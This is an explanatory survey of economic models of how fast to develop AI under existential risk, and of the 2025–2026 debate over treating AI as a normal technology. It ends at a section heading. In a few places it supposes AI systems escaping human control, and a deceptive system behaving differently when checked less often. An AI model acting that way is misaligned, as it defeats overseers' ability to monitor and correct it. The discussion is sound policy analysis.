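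Counting future people fully changes the result drastically. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and a short delay loses almost nothing. But he said that someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, since those people will die of old age if help comes too late. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about a pause because they give future people different weight.

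They can still agree on preparation. It usually costs far less than stopping, and some of it, such as protecting an AI system from theft, is useful even to a company that intends to develop AI as fast as it can.

The duty not to endanger others can nevertheless become a duty to stop. If a developer cannot reduce the risk of its next system to a level it could justify to the people it would expose, it must not build or run that system, even if waiting is expensive. This duty applies only to that system, not to AI in general. Similarly, a driver whose brakes have failed must leave the car in the garage until someone repairs them, but she does not have to give up driving.

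## Economic models of how fast to proceed while still learning, 2023 to 2026

A duty to prepare doesn't settle how fast developers may go in the meantime. Since 2023, several economists have modeled this question for AI. Like Arrow and Fisher with their valley, most of them consider the value of waiting to learn, but many also let people choose a speed instead of only "now" or "later". Their advice ranges from waiting decades to starting at once, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn and what people can undo.

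These models show what would be sensible if their assumptions were true, not what AI will do, so the assumptions matter as much as the results.

### Learning as time passes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many industries, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster comes at an unknown date and damages every industry using the technology. Some of those industries can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to drop chatbots even after finding that pupils learn less with them.

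People become more confident with each year that passes without a disaster. Similarly, a dry ceiling after a storm reassures a homeowner whose roof might leak, whether or not there is any furniture in the house.

An industry should switch when

this year's gain from switching > chance that the disaster comes this year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck.

The gain from adopting the technology grows as it improves, and the chance of disaster falls as years pass without one. Industries should therefore adopt it one after another, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

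In their numerical example, people initially see a 20% chance that a disaster will ever come. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the new technology then get stuck with it. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the best course is to take about 40 years to switch every industry to it. If it improves 1.8 points faster, the switch should take almost 60 years.

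In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. The damage it can do grows with its power, much as an AI that is better at writing software is also better at writing computer viruses. Most of the benefits of a fast-improving technology also lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. Adoption should still start sooner when the technology improves faster, even though it should finish later. With the numbers above, the first industries switch after about 9 years under the formula if the technology improves quickly and about 18 if it improves slowly.

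Companies left to themselves would switch to the technology too soon, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

Acemoglu and Lensman's weakest assumption is that people learn equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. In the slower case, people lower their estimate of the probability of a disaster from 20% to about 3% over 40 years without one, although no industry uses the technology for the first 18 years. The assumption is reasonable for a danger that researchers can find in a laboratory, but not for one that appears only when millions of people use a product. Acemoglu and Lensman chose it mostly for simplicity, and they say that early use might teach people more or increase the danger.

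### Learning only through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, made the opposite assumption, that people learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it. His model has two periods. Using the technology brings a benefit *b*, but with probability *μ* it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If it is harmful, the chance that people discover this in the first period equals the share of the economy using it.

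If people can withdraw the technology, they should either use it everywhere from the start or not at all. Using it everywhere is worthwhile when

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0,

where *δ* is how much the second period counts compared with the first. The first two terms are the average result now. The last is the value of carrying on if the technology proves safe.

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 2, the chance of harm is 60%, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Using the technology in the first period loses 0.2 on average. But there is a 40% chance that it proves safe and brings another benefit of 1 in the second period, which adds 0.36 on average after discounting. The expected gain over both periods is 0.16, so people should try the technology even though it is more likely to be harmful than safe.

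If they can't withdraw the technology, any damage continues into the second period. Using it everywhere then loses 0.38 on average, and a smaller trial also loses, so the advice reverses and they should not use it at all. At a 52% chance of harm, though, a trial in a little under half of the economy would be worthwhile, because the value of what people learned would outweigh the damage they could not undo.

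In Gans's model, delay by itself provides no information, so the only reason to hold back a technology worth trying is that people can't reverse its use. Gans also found that the more people invest in limiting damage, the less they need to learn about it beforehand.

He had in mind harms such as job losses, false information and cyberattacks. The model is sensible for these, but it also assumes that people survive the trial and that using a technology everywhere reveals whether it is harmful within one period. If the trial killed everyone, nobody would be left to use the lesson. Leaded petrol was used worldwide, but people took decades to act on the harm.

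The same caution applies to *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), which finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology in advance. Its model also assumes that people learn through use, and it caps the harm at twice the gain from one round of improvement. A company could perhaps pay for that much damage, but not for a catastrophe.

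### How much risk economic growth is worth

Charles Jones of Stanford left learning out and considered how much danger people should accept in exchange for becoming richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposed that AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but also carries a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

yearly growth > yearly risk × value of a year of life.

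Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. On that valuation, a 1% annual risk from AI is as bad as losing 6% of consumption (1% × 6), and a 2% risk is as bad as losing 12%. AI brings growth of 10%, which outweighs the loss if the risk is below about 1.7% a year. People should therefore continue with AI if the risk is 1% and switch it off immediately if it is 2%.

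Below that point, people should still stop eventually, because a year of life becomes more valuable as they get richer. How soon they should stop depends on how much extra income improves their well-being. In one version of the model, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. In another, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so well-being can't rise above a certain limit, however rich the person becomes. The table gives the results for several levels of risk. Jones calculated the results for 1% and 2%, and the others follow from his formula.

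| Yearly risk of extinction | Every doubling of income helps equally | Each doubling helps half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Use AI for 140 years, with a 50% total risk | 11 years, with a 5% total risk |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% |
| 1.5% | 7 years, 10% | 11 months, 1% |
| 2% | Stop now | Stop now |

In the left-hand column, if AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, using it is justified up to a total risk of one in three, in return for incomes 55 times as high. If the yearly risk is 2%, no use of AI is justified. Nobody can currently tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%, and Jones called both figures "completely made up".

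In another version, the risk comes all at once when people adopt AI. If extra money does less and less good, as in the right-hand column, people should accept an extinction risk of at most 4.9% to get growth of 10% a year. Unlimited wealth would raise this limit only to 7.1%. But if AI also doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, they should accept up to 29%, because extra years of life can directly make up for the years that extinction might take away, while extra money loses its value as people get richer.

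Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, looked at a danger that builds up as the economy grows. They too found that, however fast AI makes the economy grow, people should tolerate very little risk of extinction if the value of extra income falls quickly as they get richer.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is more willing to accept risk. He considers only the effects on people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", since they will all die without it. For many settings of his model, the best plan is to develop the ability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

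The main weakness of Jones's 2023 model is that it includes no way to make AI safer. He acknowledged that delaying until research had lowered the risk might be best. His rule is therefore useful for deciding whether to accept the risk that remains once nothing more can reduce it, but not for deciding whether to pause.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) started from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of their national income in response to a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. If American agencies value a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average yearly income of about $85,000.

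The right amount to spend follows from

spending on safety ÷ other spending = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

"Effectiveness" here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious figures are 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk, and 180 years of consumption for the value of a life. Their product is 1.8%.

His main estimate is much higher, at 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, or more than $4 trillion a year for the United States. By comparison, Shulman and Thornley's package included at most $10 billion for AI over a decade. Across his ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% but was zero in a third of them. None of these figures gives weight to future generations.

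The high estimate depends on guesses about how well the spending would work. Jones assumed that money could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a year's national income would achieve half of that reduction. If the spending were a fifth as effective, or if the original risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the right amount to spend would be zero. AI safety is also probably too small a field to spend trillions of dollars usefully.

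The model does give one reason to begin early. People should spend 10.2% of their income each year if the danger is twenty years away, but 16.9% if it is only five years away, because they have fewer years to do the work.

### Risk from time and risk from progress

Whether going slowly is safer depends on whether the danger builds up over time or comes with each new step. A ship could sink in a storm on any day at sea, and it could hit rocks each time it enters a harbour. A slower voyage increases the risk from storms because it takes more days, but it doesn't increase the number of times the ship enters a harbour.

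*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Bostrom's names for these two dangers. A "state risk" builds up for as long as people remain in a vulnerable state, such as being unable to stop an asteroid. A "step risk" comes from a particular event, such as switching on the first superintelligence. AI can pose both, since a system already in use might do harm on any day, and each more powerful system might behave unexpectedly.

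Suppose developers take ten steps, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and the system in use adds a further 0.2% a month. If each step takes one month, the total risk is about 12%, with 10 percentage points from the steps and 2 from the months. If each step takes six months, the steps still add 10 points but the months add 12, so the total is about 22%.

Going slowly raises the total risk in this example because nobody uses the extra months productively. If safety research in those months halved every risk, the total would fall to about 11%, slightly better than hurrying. Cutting every risk by three-quarters would lower it to about 5.5%.

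Delaying superintelligence also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that it might help them prevent, such as asteroids. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a similar point about technology in general. If some dangerous technology already exists, stopping progress isn't safe. Progress can bring better protection, and richer people are willing to pay more for safety. They conclude that the rate of progress that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technology forever, but a much weaker argument against slowing one especially dangerous kind for a few years.

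### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model people learning about a technology both by waiting and by using it. A developer decides how far to scale the technology up and can never scale it back down. The developer may know more than the regulator, but may care less about the harm to others or gain more than others do from success. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the developer knows or wants.

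The best rule in this model is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would itself scale up the technology, given the evidence so far, and forbids the developer to go further. The limit rises sooner after good news, and bad news can stop it from rising at all.

This rule protects the public even if the regulator has misjudged the developer. If the developer goes up to the limit, the public gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the developer stops short, the public loses nothing, because the developer has seen a reason for caution despite being keener on the technology than the public is. Charging the developer for scaling up within the limit could weaken this protection, because the developer might then hold back a safe technology to save money.

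Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule guarantees the public a better average result than the speed limit, whatever the developer knows and however much keener it is to proceed. They also prove that, among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later have reason to replace. This matters because a developer will not take a limit seriously if it expects the regulator to drop it.

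The "worst case" in their result concerns what the developer knows and wants, not what the technology does. A regulator that badly underestimates the danger will set the limit too high, and a catastrophe is still possible. The model also has only one developer, and the regulator can see its progress and always enforce the limit. A country that slowed its own companies would still have to worry about foreign ones.

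The paper's main argument is about learning, but slowing down also gives people time to write laws and make the technology safer. The paper shows that the speed limit still works best when this benefit is included, as long as the regulator accounts for it when setting the limit.

### What a regulator can promise

In 2026 a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project suggested capping the existential risk that each leading AI company may create, for example at 1% a month. People who want to slow AI down often also promise not to fall too far behind a rival. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considered whether a regulator can keep both promises when nobody knows how well safety research works. (Li Gan of Texas A&M University is a different economist from Joshua Gans.)

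In the model, an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers the risk from every later system. The most capable system can't meet the risk ceiling until the company has spent at least

number of times the risk has to halve × months of research for each halving.

Gan took his main figures from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI goes from automating all software engineering to beating the best human experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of it. The deadline allows a one-year delay, so the company has 30 months. The final system starts out about 57 times too dangerous, so the company has to halve the risk almost six times. If it puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and it needs about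 17 months.

That fits into 30 months. But if safety research works only half as well as assumed, the company needs about 34 months, and no rule can meet the limits on both danger and delay. If research is less than 57% as productive as in the main scenario, the regulator has to accept more danger, allow a longer delay, or find a better way to do the research.

Research productivity of exactly 57% would still not be enough, because the company also has to develop the AI. Gan found a plan that works at 69% or above, in which the company spends a year only on safety and then develops AI at the usual speed. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69%, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, but customers get nothing for two and a half years. If research is as productive as the main scenario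 assumes, a less disruptive plan would reduce the value customers receive over five years by about 4%. Nobody knows whether any plan would work between 57% and 69%.

In the main scenario, the best time for a year-long pause is at the start. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so early research protects people from nearly all of it. From about month 16, a short pause that leaves safety research at its usual level does more harm than good, because the system already in use is by then very dangerous and there is little progress left to protect.

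Delaying the pause can sometimes lower the risk. Suppose safety research becomes three times as productive when researchers can study stronger systems, and half of what they learn from weak systems stops being useful later. In that case, the best time to begin the pause is after about nine months, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% if the pause begins at once. Even so, the company starts the pause about halfway through, before the danger becomes obvious.

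Gan also tested a case in which safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a proposal to reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because it slows development by a year and people live with dangerous systems for longer.

The weakest assumption in the main scenario is that lessons from weak systems remain fully useful for strong ones, a point on which Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree. If half of that knowledge is lost, Gan's plan fails unless research is more productive than the scenario assumes. The regulator also has to know the monthly risk to cap it, and nobody can measure that reliably. Even if perfectly enforced, Gan's combined ceiling for three companies, just under 5% a month, would permit a total risk of up to 77% over 30 months.

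### Acting before harm, and the numbers nobody has

The models differ in what they let people learn and what they let people undo:

| Model | Where learning comes from | What people can't undo | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time passing | Use of the technology in some industries | Switch gradually, with the least dangerous industries first |
| Gans, on adoption | Use | Nothing in one version, all use in the other | Try it everywhere if people can withdraw it and harm is not too likely; otherwise be more careful |
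| Jones, on growth | Nowhere, because the risk is known | Extinction | Use AI only while growth is worth the risk |
| Jones, on spending | Nowhere, but spending lowers the risk | Extinction | Usually spend at least 1% of national income on safety |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both time and use | Scaling up | Set a limit that changes with the evidence |
| Gan | Safety research | Loss of control | Promise a ceiling and a deadline only if research is productive enough |

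Gans is mostly right about one kind of danger and Acemoglu and Lensman about another, although they seem to contradict each other. If a chatbot gives bad advice about recipes, its makers will learn more from a month of ordinary use than from a year of discussion, and they can correct it. If an AI system might escape human control, letting it try is too dangerous a way to learn. A single system could pose both dangers, so it might be reasonable to release it quickly for some uses and hold it back from others.

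When a mistake would be permanent, the models give good reasons to act before harm appears. People can introduce the technology gradually, limit how fast it scales up, or pay for research while the systems are still weak. Such preparation is useful because of what people learn or build in the time it gives them, so delay is not valuable in itself. A government that slows AI down without making it safer gives up some of the benefits and may increase the danger.

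These models rely on guesses about the risk from AI rather than measurements, so exact results such as 15.8% of national income are no more reliable than those guesses. Acemoglu and Lensman took a survey's median estimate of existential risk, about 10%, and doubled it to include lesser disasters. Jones invented the yearly risks in his first paper and chose a range for his second. Gan used a forecasting group's judgement that the risk was 75%, while noting that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%.

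The points where the advice reverses are more useful, because they show what people most need to find out. To follow Jones's first rule, for example, a government only needs to know whether the risk is above or below about 1.7% a year. For Gan's two promises, it needs to know how much safety research lowers the danger and how much of that protection still works on stronger systems. Nobody has measured the first in terms of risk, and the second is still in dispute.

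## The dispute over whether AI resembles earlier technologies, 2025 and 2026

Economists who model AI have to make assumptions about how people will learn of its dangers and what they will be able to undo. Since April 2025, two groups of writers have argued about those assumptions. One group expects AI to spread slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes, as they did with electricity and cars, while the other expects it to improve faster than institutions can respond. The evidence for slow spread is good in cases where hospitals, banks and courts have to adopt AI before it can do harm. It is much less reassuring about attackers, or about a system that pursues its own aims, because those dangers don't depend on adoption by slow-moving institutions.

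### The case for treating AI as normal

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They used "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, and that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. The word does not mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

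A new AI method can appear suddenly, but developers then have to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with electric power. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines.

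They think AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are most serious. They had earlier listed about fifty uses of software that makes decisions about people based on predictions, such as who will commit a crime. Most used statistical methods that were decades old, partly because complicated systems fail in ways that tests miss. For example, Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in tests it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases.

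When AI spreads slowly, people can also test a system in small jobs before trusting it with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off, and nobody would put it in charge of anything important. This is their answer to a famous thought experiment in which an AI is told to make as many paperclips as it can and turns the whole world into them.

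Utah is using roughly this method for AI that prescribes medicine. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

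A staged start like this will catch common mistakes but can miss rare ones. If the AI made a harmful mistake with one patient in a thousand, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 500 patients (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). That is acceptable for acne cream, but much less so for a heart drug. The method also relies on the AI behaving the same way when doctors check less often, which a deceptive system might not do.

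### Speculative risks and missing probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether YR4 would hit was already determined, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Catastrophic misalignment, in their view, similarly depends on assumptions about AI systems that researchers can check. They think the chance of nuclear war, by contrast, depends mostly on events that nobody can know about yet.

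The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander and his colleagues replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They had recently published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. They doubted that anyone could separate the two kinds of risk. Someone who knew the future would also put the chance of nuclear war at 0% or 100%, and forecasters disagree widely about that chance. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more.

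The AI Futures Project also objected that being very unsure about a danger does not justify acting as if it were absent. Its example came from early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extended the growth curve and expected a pandemic. Others noted that the world rarely changes quickly and thought the worst outcomes unlikely, even if they could not say why. Anyone who waited for certainty started preparing too late. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had picked an alarm that proved right, and that others, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing.

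The asteroid is a good argument for preparing. Astronomers kept measuring even though the 2% chance of impact might really have been zero, because measuring cost little and could show whether anybody needed to do more. Narayanan and Kapoor draw much the same lesson for AI. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal and to pay for more research on AI's risks. They disagree with Alexander about what else a government may do before the results come in.

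Narayanan and Kapoor also reject attempts to calculate the answer. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the cards. There is no such record for AI catastrophe and no precise model of it, so they regard the published probabilities as personal judgements, which often differ by factors of ten or more. The costs and benefits of each policy are also unknown, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it is uncertain whether some policies would raise or lower the risk.

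Narayanan and Kapoor are right that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are weak, but a government that refuses to use them must still choose a policy, even if it chooses to leave companies alone. Alexander and his colleagues pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about AI eroding social trust, for which nobody has a precise model either. Narayanan and Kapoor give more useful advice when they recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. For example, protecting hospitals from hackers helps whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

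### The objection from legitimacy

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to restricting AI on moral grounds. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government may therefore spend money on defences against AI misuse, but it needs a much stronger justification before it requires a licence to build a model. They say this concern motivated many of the scholars who opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024, though some of the bill's other opponents were companies protecting their own interests.

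The AI Futures Project asked whether their own aims would pass. They want to stop AI from entrenching discrimination, but people disagree about what counts as discrimination and what the state should do about it.

The principle is also less helpful when one person's freedom puts other people in danger. Suppose reasonable people disagree about whether a new AI system could kill its developer's neighbours. A government that forbids the system acts on a belief the developer rejects, but a government that allows it exposes the neighbours to danger because of a belief they reject. Both the developer and the neighbours can object, so the principle doesn't settle whose objection should prevail.

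The dispute affects how a government should restrict AI. American law has stopped companies from selling untested medicines since 1938, and few people think this is illegitimate, because people widely accept that medicines can be poisonous. Far fewer people accept that AI could escape human control. A government that wants to restrict AI to prevent this should have evidence that sceptics can examine, and should choose the mildest restriction likely to work.

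### Resilience or nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain a dangerous capability. For AI, it includes controls on exporting chips, licenses for building powerful models, and bans on publishing model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor reject most of these measures in favor of resilience, by which they mean acting before harm occurs so that people can limit the damage when it does.

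They explain why using the example of phishing, in which a criminal's message tricks somebody into giving up a password. Whether a persuasive email is for marketing or for fraud depends on what the sender does with it, and the AI that writes it doesn't have that information. Making the AI refuse would mostly inconvenience honest users. Email filters and secure browsers work better, and they work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

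They also think nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If thousands of products rely on the same few models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every product built on that model, as worm writers did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if a government's main defence is to keep a model secret, one theft leaves everyone exposed.

Their position still requires a lot of preparation. Among the measures they want governments to start on now are:

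- early warning systems, and compulsory reports when AI causes harm;
- transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, with legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers;
- more technical experts in government and more international cooperation;
- help for defenders, such as software makers, to adopt AI themselves;
- protection for the free press and other foundations of democracy.

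They would also cautiously encourage competition and the release of open models. They admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and say governments should be ready to change course.

Alexander and his colleagues agreed with much of the list and called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". They doubted that spreading AI widely makes it easier to respond to a shock. They wrote that a government could more easily cut off a terrorist group's money in a world with a few large banks than in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. They also noted that giving AI to defenders does not help if the defenders' AI is also misaligned.

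Resilience is a good response to harms that leave most of society functioning. For example, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA would protect people from terrorists whether they used AI or a library. Resilience would help much less after a permanent loss of control, because nobody would be in a position to organise the recovery.

### Thompson's objection and the reply of May 2026

The American journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised *AI as Normal Technology* as some of the wisest writing on AI and accepted much of its economics. He noted that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and the number of radiologists was still rising. He was more worried about AI's dangers, writing that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

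Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, Thompson argued that AI is abnormal because its abilities can emerge without its developers knowing, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. The difference he describes is real, since a carmaker who fits a bigger engine knows that the car will go faster, while an AI developer who trains a bigger model has to test it to find out what it can do.

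They did not reject all extraordinary action, but thought it needed more justification the more of three marks it had:

- **Precaution:** it restricts people because of harm that somebody expects, rather than harm that anyone has demonstrated, especially when a milder measure would do.
- **Restrictions on people who are not directly responsible:** it limits the company that made a tool instead of the criminal who misuses it.
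- **Bypassing normal government:** it relies on emergency powers or executive orders instead of the usual democratic process.

An emergency presidential decree banning open models would meet all three marks. A licensing law passed by Congress after long debate would meet only the first two, and a voluntary test before release would rank low on all of them. The marks are useful for comparing policies, but the first counts against nearly any attempt to act before harm occurs, and only such attempts can prevent an irreversible catastrophe. The second fits misuse better than misalignment, in which a company's system causes harm without a criminal's involvement.

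Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that strict nonproliferation would not work for long. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make, and they have still needed a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no equivalent of uranium, and the two say open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually researchers' travel.

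After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. The law that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also gave up most of its controls on encryption.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of resilience is automated software that searches programs for security flaws. For years it has found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download it, but defenders benefited more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet was less secure, with 15-year-olds knocking major websites offline, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

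If restricting a model gives defenders only a few months, they have to use those months well, which is a reason to combine restrictions with efforts to build resilience. A hospital that needs three months to repair its software benefits greatly if a hacking tool's release is delayed by that long. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restrictions may help in the short run and that the American government has done little to build resilience. They warn that if the government continues to neglect resilience, it will be forced into harsher measures that work less well.

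### Speed of capability gains

AI has improved faster than most people expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous eighteen months, including his own. He found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

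| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
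| Large effects on national income or employment (most forecasters) | None yet | None yet |

In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.

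Todd's "almost everyone" is a slight overstatement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a different set of forecasts and found that the median forecast was mostly close. For FrontierMath at the end of 2025, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The big miss was on a test of hacking skills, where AI beat the forecast by 20 percentage points. The boldest forecasters predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

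Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend, on an index that combines many tests. The index is from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, from the same month, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. All six, including the index's top two models, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

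Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average on such tasks. They also explained why test scores overstate how useful models are. Tests tend to cover tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models specifically for the tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all this evidence, because they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view. They think outside obstacles would hold AI back even if it learned to improve itself, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong in that case. Thompson cites the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who puts the chance of self-improving AI by 2028 at 60%.

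One of their forecasts about AI's abilities now looks doubtful. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting political events. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he had thought AI forecasters were far behind but changed his mind within a year, though he also works with a company that makes them. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judged that AI equalled or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Equalling the best people would not refute the prediction, but AI would not have to improve much more to do so.

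The gap between AI's test scores and its performance at real work also gives people less protection against attackers than against unemployment. An employer needs AI that does a job well nearly every time, but a hacker can keep trying until an attack works. An attack that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

### Speed of adoption

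In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using AI that generates text or images. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Three years after personal computers went on sale, only 20% of people had one, but they were expensive, whereas chatbots can be free.

The AI Futures Project replied that "AI as Normal Technology" focused on the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. In one study, 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT when making clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

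Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people can have access to a tool without relying on it. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included using it to type up dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor also noted that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained its more powerful "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

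The surveys of doctors measure different things, and both are now old. More recent figures are also mixed. By the end of 2025, AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks, which was more than forecasters expected but still a small share. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that AI's impact is far from even across the economy, and they expect it to become less even.

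An average rate of adoption also obscures how quickly the users who matter most for catastrophic risk adopt AI. In Alexander and his colleagues' scenario, these are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and can use a new model for their own research on the day they finish it. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay because so much of it is secret. So AI could spread through the economy as slowly as electricity did and still change very quickly inside a few organisations.

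### Tracing causes

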